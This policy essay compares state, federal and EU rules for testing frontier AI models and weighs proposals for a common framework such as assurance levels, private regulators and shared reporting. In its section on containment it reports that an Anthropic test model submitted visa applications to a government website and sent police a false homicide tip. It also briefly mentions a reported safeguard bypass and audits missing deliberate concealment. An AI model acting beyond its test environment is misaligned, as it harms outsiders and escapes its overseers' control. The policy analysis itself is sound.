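The company can give federal testers access to the model without publishing anything, since SB 53 does not count this as deployment. But letting a bank use the model to find security holes in its own network does count. The company would therefore have to publish a transparency report on 1 March under California's law, and probably under New York's and Illinois's too, since they follow California's closely. The public would learn of a powerful hacking model while the bank was still repairing its systems. The company could redact details that endanger cybersecurity, but it could not withhold the whole report.

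SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If the company's agreement with the government counts as a contract and requires secrecy about the early release, the duty to publish might not apply. But the White House has not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had a lawful reason for not publishing.

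Testing time may also be short. The Code treats 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, as appropriate for most evaluations. If outside evaluators could work during the federal review, both would fit into February. If the review's reported limits on access prevented this, the company would need about 58 days instead of 30. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release timetables should allow for the government's 30 days.

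If a test result is classified, a company's report to the AI Office could comply fully with the Code and still omit the most alarming finding. Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA) finds that the model can take over a power station's controls, a capability the company's own tests missed. The published text of Executive Order 14409 lets agencies share such assessments with developers "as appropriate". Even if the NSA shared this finding, American secrecy law might forbid the company to pass it on, and the Code allows signatories to withhold information when national security law requires it.

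### Clauses that accept another regime's rules

An equivalence clause lets a company satisfy one law by complying with another. SB 53 has one for incident reports. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead. The company in the example would still need its framework and transparency report, because the clause covers only incident reports. It also could not rely on its reports to the AI Office, because only federal documents can be designated.

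New York has a similar clause but requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time, according to Cooley. California's clause applies even if the federal rule requires no report to the state, so the emergency office could stop hearing about incidents directly.

The clause could also make non-binding federal guidance enforceable, because once a developer has chosen the federal document, breaking it violates California law. In October 2026 a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, which it called "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce this. The statement alone probably does not qualify for California's clause, because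 it does not define an incident or set out a reporting procedure. If officials turned it into detailed guidance and California designated it, a company could face a state fine for breaking a federal rule that carries no federal penalty.

When a company describes in its Californian framework how it uses international standards and best practices, it can cite its work under the Code. This saves effort but does not create a legal presumption. Even if the company followed the Code perfectly, California's attorney general could still sue it for breaking a promise in that framework.

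Under a mutual recognition agreement, two governments accept each other's examiners. The EU and the United States have had one since 1998 for products such as radio equipment, so an approved American laboratory can check a device against European rules. The manufacturer doesn't need a second laboratory but still has to meet both sets of rules. The EU AI Act allows foreign bodies to assess high-risk AI systems under such agreements, but this provision does not cover the duties for general-purpose models.

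No agreement of this kind covers tests of frontier models. Governments would first need to agree on the tests and on a way to approve laboratories, and they have done neither. The company could send the British institute's findings to the AI Office as evidence, but the office would not have to accept them in place of what the Code requires.

### A single federal rule

Congress could remove much of the duplication in American rules by preempting, or overriding, state law. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would preempt, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State laws on the use or deployment of AI would remain in force.

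SB 53 covers both development, through its rules on internal use, and deployment, when its transparency report is due. Representative Lori Trahan, who wrote the draft bill with Jay Obernolte, tried to settle how it would affect state laws by explaining in an accompanying document that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general able to enforce the federal standards. But Roll Call points out that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

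If Congress had passed the draft in January 2027, the company would have faced a single set of American rules in March 2028, stricter in some ways than the states' rules. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, the draft requires audits twice a year by licensed organisations and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. It also gives CAISI $100 million a year but does not let a federal agency veto a release. Its preemption of state rules would have ended in January 2030, and the company might then have had to rebuild the state compliance programmes it had closed.

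Supporters of a single framework want it to protect the public without slowing innovation. Trahan's document argues that rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers belong at the federal level because federal officials can carry them out better. This is persuasive for national security, since no state has the NSA's intelligence about attackers. A federal system would also spare companies from sending nearly the same summary to three offices.

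Opponents fear that Congress will lock in today's rules. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current minimum for state laws into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts. His group praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but did not think this justified overriding the states.

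Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a law suited to California could work badly at the federal level. SB 53's definitions may become outdated, as the law itself states, but California's legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year and can amend it. Congress has not yet passed a law on testing frontier models. The group therefore wants federal agencies to have the power to set binding standards without waiting for a new statute.

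The usual alternative to preemption is a federal minimum that leaves stronger state laws in force. Companies would still have some duplicate work, but Massachusetts could require outside evaluations. That seems the better tradeoff for now, because the three existing state laws are similar enough that a company can mostly comply with them together. Preemption would therefore save less work than one might expect from the phrase "50 different rules." The case for a single rule would be much stronger if several states each required their own evaluations every few months.

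The administration has also gone to court, with the Justice Department joining xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That law does not cover frontier testing, but a win for xAI might encourage similar suits. Cooley notes that the California and New York laws remain in force until Congress or a court acts.

### When one government's access delays another's

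Executive Order 14409 places the federal review before a model's release to "other trusted partners", which implies that the American government reviews the model first. The order does not mention foreign governments.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the United States had tested them. An official said this was the policy for every new frontier model and was intended to make American systems secure before sharing (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. So one government's access can delay another's, even without a published rule.

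The administration reversed the request within three weeks, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Two days later, Conner still listed foreign access among the questions the unpublished framework left open. A company planning a release for 2028 cannot tell whether the British institute may start testing on 31 January, on 1 March or after the launch.

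There is a sensible argument for letting the United States go first. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, each additional group with access adds some risk of a leak before engineers fix them. But a second government may find what the first missed, as the two institutes' differing results for OpenAI's o1 suggest. If the British testers had to wait until 1 March, they would have two weeks before the public launch.

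Delays also affect trust between allies. After the June export controls on Anthropic's models, some foreign governments doubted they could depend on American AI, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* argues that the controls made other countries more eager to have their own AI. The British government is preparing to call for international regulation, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

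The company's obligations under American and EU law could conflict directly. If the US government had barred all foreign nationals from the model and the EU's AI Office demanded access under Article 92 of the AI Act, the company would break American law by agreeing. If it refused, it would risk an EU fine of up to 3 per cent of its turnover, or $60 million. Article 92 makes no exception for developers whose own government forbids access.

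### Gaps in the law

Seven gaps would remain even if the company obeyed every rule that applied to its release. Some exist because no rule requires the work, and others because nobody knows how to do it well.

| Gap | Nearest rule | Missing from the law | Missing from knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | State risk summaries | A right for outsiders to test the model | Fairly little |
| Containment of tests | Rules on protecting model weights | A minimum standard for isolating tests | Fairly little |
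| Harms outside the catastrophic list | The EU's wider definition of systemic risk | A testing duty in the United States | Good measures of some harms, such as manipulation |
| A failed test | The developer's own thresholds | A fixed legal consequence | An agreed level of danger |
| Open weights after release | Duties before release | Clear responsibility for altered copies | Safeguards that survive alteration |
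| Groups of agents | General duties to assess risk | A duty to test groups | A sound test for large groups |
| Other languages | A list of supported languages | A duty to test in each of them | Reliable automated grading |

Suppose the company finished training in October 2027 and used the model to help build its successor until March. None of the three state laws would give an outsider the right to test the model during those months. SB 53 requires the company to send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, so a company that makes few assessments has little to send. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give the government a closer look at how companies use AI to develop new models.

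Containment rules are weak. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it protects unreleased weights, and the Code has much more detailed security rules. Both do much more to prevent theft of the model than to stop a model under test from reaching other people's computers. The Code also requires realistic tests, which makes such an accident more likely.

In 2026 one of Anthropic's testing models submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public website, without hacking its systems, according to Curi and colleagues. The department did not process them. An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Both incidents were far too small to meet the states' definitions of catastrophic risk. Engineers already know how to disconnect a test from the internet and monitor it, so a legislature could require both measures without waiting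 for new research.

The states' list of harms deliberately leaves out many others. Under SB 53, the deaths or losses must come from a single incident. If a model acting alone defrauded 20,000 households of $60,000 each in separate frauds, the losses would total $1.2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the $1 billion threshold. The act also excludes falls in the value of shares. Zweifel-Keegan observes that the Great American AI Act draft covers neither bias nor child safety, so it would not fill those gaps. Other laws may punish such harms afterwards, but they generally do not require developers to test for them before release.

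The most serious legal gap concerns what must happen when a model fails its tests. If the model scored above the company's own danger threshold and testers could defeat its safeguards, the Code would require the company to hold the model back until the company judged the risk acceptable, and the AI Office could intervene if it disagreed. In the three states, the company would have to do whatever it had promised in its framework, which might be only to hold a meeting of senior managers. A bad result in the voluntary British or American tests would have no automatic legal consequence.

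### Gaps in knowledge

A legislature could require safeguards on open-weight models, but developers do not know how to build safeguards that reliably survive retraining by others. Incident reporting also becomes unreliable after release, because a developer may never learn how someone used a copy of the model on a private server.

The administration excluded open models from its federal framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for China's open models because it depends on developers' cooperation.

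SB 53 requires only a list of the languages a model supports, so a company could comply even if it had tested the model's refusals only in English. The Code's rule that tests must be a reasonable guide to real behaviour arguably requires more. Testing in more languages is mostly feasible. If a model supported 40 languages and testers sent 300 harmful requests in each, people would need about 400 hours to check the 12,000 answers at two minutes apiece. Reliable grading is harder at a larger scale, because automated graders work better in some languages than in others.

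Groups of agents are the hardest case. American state law defines catastrophic risk by what "a frontier model" does, without mentioning groups. A prosecutor could argue that a thousand copies of one model are still that model, so the wording may matter less than the lack of a method for evaluating groups. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, note that existing policies often do not directly address who authorises agents, who monitors them and who can intervene.

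Testers cannot simply scale up results from a small group of agents. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, while the 1,200 that shared a message board before the Hugging Face attack formed 719,400. Most pairs never interact, but a plan that one agent discovers can spread to all the others, and a ten-agent test may never produce that plan. Nobody has shown how large a test group must be to predict the behaviour of a thousand agents, so a legislator who wanted to require such a test would not know what group size to specify.

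## Proposals for a common framework

Several groups have proposed ways to join these rules into one system. Some would grade audits by how far people can rely on them. Others would license private companies as regulators, have one technical body write test methods, or put the whole system into a statute or treaty. A government could combine parts of all these proposals because they solve different problems.

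### Grading confidence in an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
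| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; staff interviews | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and computing records; any decision or document | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

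An AAL-1 auditor relies largely on the company's account of what it did. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January, they considered AAL-1 already feasible and thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 if investment began soon.

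Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about its developer. For example, an auditor who spent three weeks on Anthropic's public chatbot in November 2026 could have assessed it correctly without learning anything about the company's three stronger, unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire after any significant change.

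The levels would make weak audits easier to recognise. The Illinois audit law does not give auditors access to the model, so an audit that met the law's minimum requirements could fall short of AAL-1. But the levels do not specify what a company has to achieve. Brundage and colleagues would check developers against their own policies, existing law and good industry practice, and they concede that existing law contains few substantive standards. They also concentrate on closed models. Several of them work for organisations that test or insure AI, which could gain from a larger market for audits, but this does not make the scale less useful.

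### Private regulators with public goals

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments set targets for regulation and license private regulators to decide how to meet them. Every developer covered by the law would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete on price and efficiency, and the government would suspend or revoke the licence of any that missed the targets. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

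Their main example is a market for red-teaming AI models for biological weapons risks. A government announces the date from which frontier developers must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group decides which applicants can give "high confidence" that a model will not help terrorists make a listed toxin. The experts first interpret that phrase case by case and later add more specific requirements. The red-teaming companies choose their own methods, so a company that invents a cheaper or better test can win customers.

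Hadfield and Clark expect the market for private regulation to work across borders without a treaty. They imagine seven private regulators that check facial recognition software for unequal treatment of different groups. Canada licenses all seven, Japan the first six, and the United Arab Emirates the last four. A software company that hires regulator 1 can sell in Canada and Japan, while one that hires regulator 4 can sell in all three. Each government keeps its own targets, and a company may need only one regulator.

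Frontier AI may have too few developers for competition between regulators to work. METR counted twelve with published safety policies. If six regulators shared them equally, each would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income, which gives it a strong reason to please them. Hadfield and Clark accept that competition could fail in a small market. They also cite the credit rating agencies, which had legal protection from liability and no formal government supervision before the 2008 financial crisis.

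*Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to compare ways for governments to reward the regulators. It finds that paying a bounty for each unsafe company caught discourages regulators from investing in better methods, because companies adjust their behaviour to how hard regulators look. The paper recommends rewarding regulators by default and withholding the reward when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. Its model assumes a government strong enough to make every developer hire a regulator, which no American law on frontier AI yet requires.

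In a voluntary variant, developers that choose to join get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing the model, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private regulator loses its licence for negligence, all its clients lose their protection, which gives developers a reason to avoid lenient regulators. However, officials might hesitate to revoke a licence if that exposed five careful companies to lawsuits because of a sixth.

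### One body for test methods

In 2024, Paskov and colleagues proposed an EU taskforce that would focus on the quality of tests and leave enforcement to the AI Office. The taskforce would keep a list of systemic risks, publish evaluation standards and update them, perhaps every twelve months. It would also approve outside evaluators and audit the methods and results of evaluations, including the AI Office's own.

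A common framework would promote four qualities in a test. The EU Code already requires the first three: results must be accurate within the test, be a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside it, and be reproducible. The fourth is portability, meaning that another laboratory can run the test on its own equipment without weeks of engineering. The UK institute's Inspect software already helps by giving testers a common platform.

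Paskov and colleagues suggest placing the taskforce in either the scientific panel or the advisory forum, both created by the AI Act. Members of the scientific panel must be independent of AI companies. The advisory forum can include industry experts and has a permanent seat for CEN, one of the European standards bodies, which would give the taskforce a way to contribute to international standards. The panel seems the better choice for approving evaluators, since a developer's employee should not help decide who may examine the developer.

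*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* has a wider scope but far less institutional detail. It recommends balancing common tests with local ones, testing throughout a system's life, training qualified examiners, fitting tests to each company's role, and taking advice from many countries and groups. It does not name a body to carry out these steps or propose powers for one.

The International Network of government institutes could help write evaluation methods, because its members have already run joint tests and published guidance. It has no power over developers and China is not a member, which would make it a weak regulator, but these limits matter less for writing methods.

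Public red-teaming exercises show how a shared method could make use of local knowledge. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three. NIST's 2024 pilot was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. Among other tasks, they tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food. The testers for a second exercise, on office software, came from the 30 highest scorers. In the third, Singapore and its partners tested models for bias across nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues think the method could be used in most countries developing AI, but they helped run the exercises. The tasks are also much better suited to everyday harms than to biological weapons, because no government would invite the public to try to get a model's help with such weapons.

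### Statutes and treaties

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the United States treat advanced models somewhat like nuclear materials and dangerous germs. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require its own safeguards, much as laboratories handling deadlier viruses need stricter containment. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as federal examiners do at large banks, and companies that hid known risks would face legal consequences.

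Six months is very little time. The agencies could probably agree by then that a model able to guide a beginner to a working pathogen belongs in the top level, but choosing a test that reliably identifies such a model is much harder, as the trial with 153 beginners suggests.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would also require developers to report confidentially to the federal government every quarter on how far AI is automating their research and how people oversee it. Developers would have to report material changes within four business days. This reporting addresses a weakness of any fixed standard, which models could outgrow between reviews if AI greatly speeds up AI research.

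Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. But if a company's chips can perform 10^27 operations in a year and its records account for only 90 per cent of them, the missing 10^26 operations are enough to train a model at the threshold used by California, New York and Illinois. Verification is hardest between rival governments. Brundage and colleagues think that an agreement between the United States and China might need AAL-4 audits, which nobody can yet carry out.

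A treaty could also take other forms. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) considered a ban on spreading the technology, a system of verified limits and an international monopoly on advanced AI. They concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible, but that some policies would help under all three.

### The designs side by side

The last column combines *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* with ARI's reporting duty.

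| Component | Assurance levels | Regulatory markets | EU taskforce | Statutory model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of testing | Misuse, unintended behaviour, security and social harms, across the company | Whatever outcomes each government sets | Systemic risks under the AI Act | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Evaluator independence | Conflict-of-interest rules; at AAL-3, someone other than the developer pays | Government licence, but the developer chooses and pays | Taskforce approves and reviews evaluators | Dedicated examiners inside companies |
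| Access | Grows with the level | Set by the private regulator | Model internals, versions without safeguards, information on training data | From inside the company, while it makes decisions |
| Method and quality | Auditor chooses methods under common criteria | Regulators compete to develop methods | Four qualities, with regular updates | Required safeguards for each hazard level |
| Reporting | Full report to the board and sometimes regulators; public summary | Regulators show governments their results | Detailed test records to the taskforce | Confidential quarterly reports on automated research |
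| Bad result | Recommendations; a certificate may lapse | Regulator can fine the developer or impose requirements | AI Office can use its existing powers | Stronger safeguards; legal consequences for hiding risks |

All four proposals rely on outsiders with access to more than the public product, and assign someone to check or choose them. They differ on who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark insist that elected governments should. They argue that people disagree about how to weigh AI's benefits against its dangers, and that engineers have no special authority to settle the question. By contrast, they say, private engineers could write boiler standards in the 1830s without much public oversight because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. Hadfield and Clark also found AI standards hard to access. They paid about $2,500 for fourteen international ones,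 under a licence that forbade them to share copies.

None of the designs gives a number for acceptable risk. "High confidence" could mean a 1 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and Hadfield and Clark leave that choice to the expert group.

Most proposals also say little about what should happen in the days after a bad result. The American ban on Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 shows why this gap matters. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, says that Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. The ban came about a day after these events began. It is unclear whether anyone else had confirmed the finding, and Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern.

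A common framework could set out steps between ignoring such a finding and shutting the product down. For example, a second laboratory might have five days to repeat the attack. Meanwhile, the developer could limit the model to vetted customers, and could appeal if officials wanted to go further. Brundage and colleagues, Hadfield and Clark, and Paskov and colleagues do not specify these steps.

### How European regulators share tests of banks

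Finance already has a system for recognising red-team tests carried out in another country. The European Central Bank published TIBER-EU in 2018 as a common method for attacking banks' live systems with the banks' permission. A specialist firm first studies who might attack a particular bank and how. A red team then imitates those attackers for at least twelve weeks. Only a small group at the bank knows about the exercise, so the staff who defend the network react as they would to a real attack. Afterwards, the red team and the defenders review the attack together, and the bank writes a plan to fix the weaknesses the red team found.

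An official from the responsible authority follows the test from start to finish. If the test meets the requirements, the authority issues an attestation, which authorities in other EU countries can recognise. A bank that operates in Germany and Spain can therefore avoid repeating the test. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required selected financial firms to undergo such tests since January 2025, normally at least every three years.

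The attestation confirms only that the test was done properly. The test has no pass mark, so a bank can receive an attestation even if the red team reached its most important systems. The Spanish authority can accept the German test and still be more concerned about the findings than the German authority is.

Frontier AI lacks most of the conditions that make this possible:

- A common method: European law sets out the stages of a bank test, while AI evaluators mostly design their own.
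- Approved testers: the finance rules require expertise, insurance, and certification or a formal code of conduct. AI evaluators have AEF-1, which they apply to themselves.
- An official witness: no authority routinely follows a private evaluation of a frontier model and vouches for it to other governments.
- Shared law: the financial authorities work under the same EU rules on secrecy. The American, British and European bodies that test AI do not.
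- A fairly stable target: a bank's main systems may change slowly enough for a test every three years, but a developer may replace its best model within weeks.

Governments could supply the first three by agreement. The fourth would need something like a treaty on confidential information, and the fifth would need much more frequent tests.

A drug company can organise its application in the same format, the Common Technical Document, for the United States, the EU and Japan, but each regulator makes its own decision. American and European regulators also rely on each other's factory inspections. Before relying on European inspections, the Americans assessed every EU country's inspectorate, finishing in 2019.

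Medical devices are a less encouraging precedent. Hadfield and Clark say that a global effort to harmonise device rules began in 1992 and failed after twenty years, largely because countries could not coordinate changes to their laws.

### The arguments over a single system

The usual argument for a common framework is that it would save money. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, five separate AAL-1 audits would cost between $1.5 million and $3 million. That is a small expense for a company with $2 billion in revenue, but it might be significant for a start-up. The shortage of evaluators is a better argument, since experts who repeat tests have less time to evaluate new models and develop better methods.

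Against this, a single test gives developers one target. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the tendency of people to optimise for a measure once their compliance depends on it. A single test can also miss the same danger everywhere. Suppose that any one laboratory has a 30 per cent chance of missing a particular ability. If three laboratories test independently, the chance that all of them miss it is:

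0.3^3 = 0.027

That is less than 3 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if all three governments rely on one shared test. Real laboratories read the same papers and borrow each other's tasks, so having three would help less than this, but would probably still be worthwhile.

In aviation, one regulator's mistake spread to other countries that recognized its certification. Regulators around the world relied heavily on America's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, but the American authority had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes killed 346 people. Hadfield and Clark blame underfunded government oversight. European regulators did their own review before they let the aircraft fly again.

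Supporters of a common framework can reply that laboratories could share rules for running and reporting tests while each keeps some tasks secret and chooses some of its own methods. This would preserve much of the protection that comes from variety, but it would make results harder to compare.

Paskov and colleagues accept that setting rigid standards early could hold back a young science, discourage new evaluators and create a false sense of security. They propose revising the standards regularly, but warn that bureaucracy could make the taskforce too slow to do so. An expiry date would be a stronger protection, since a standard nobody renewed within 18 months would lapse. Developers would then have no standard for a time, which may be better than following one that no longer works.

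Negotiators may agree only on the weakest rule that every country can accept. This risk is greatest for thresholds, where governments' values and interests differ most. It is smaller for questions such as whether reports must include the number of attempts, because no country gains much by leaving that out.

Security secrets are the hardest obstacle to overcome. A government that knows how to make a model attack power stations will not share the test with a rival, and perhaps not with an ally. Software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's confidential material may help a little. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried it, but so far only on small models that are not in public use, according to Brundage and colleagues. Even if it worked at full scale, a government would still have to trust the result of a test it could not read.

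### Common reports and separate thresholds

These objections are much weaker against a more modest arrangement. Governments could agree on a common form for reporting tests and common criteria for evaluators, while each sets its own danger thresholds and does not share its secret tests.

Suppose an approved evaluator reports that a model, with its safeguards off and five attempts at each attack, completed 28 of 100 simulated attacks. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 19 to 37 per cent. One country requires stronger safeguards above 25 per cent and another above 40 per cent. The country with the 40 per cent threshold can accept the result, because the whole interval is below it. The other country cannot tell whether the model exceeds 25 per cent, so it can ask for a larger test or require the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Neither has to repeat the original work or adopt the other's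 view of acceptable risk.

Medicines regulators already work much like this. Hadfield and Clark's market would also let governments recognise the same examiner while setting different targets. *Radical Optionality* recommends introducing reporting duties and secure channels between governments as soon as possible, because they build regulators' abilities without creating large barriers to innovation.

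The arrangement has one technical weakness, which is that a threshold of 25 per cent is meaningful only for a particular set of tasks. A developer that could choose its evaluator could lower its score by picking one with harder tasks. Governments would therefore need a small group of shared tasks to measure how difficult each laboratory's set is. If a reference model solved 50 per cent of one laboratory's tasks and 20 per cent of another's, the two sets should have different thresholds. Developers would have an incentive to game the shared tasks, so the laboratories would have to keep them secret and replace them often.

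It would also let each government set a threshold so high that no model reached it. Other countries could see the score and decide whether to allow the model into their markets, but that would not protect them from a model that attacked their computers from abroad.
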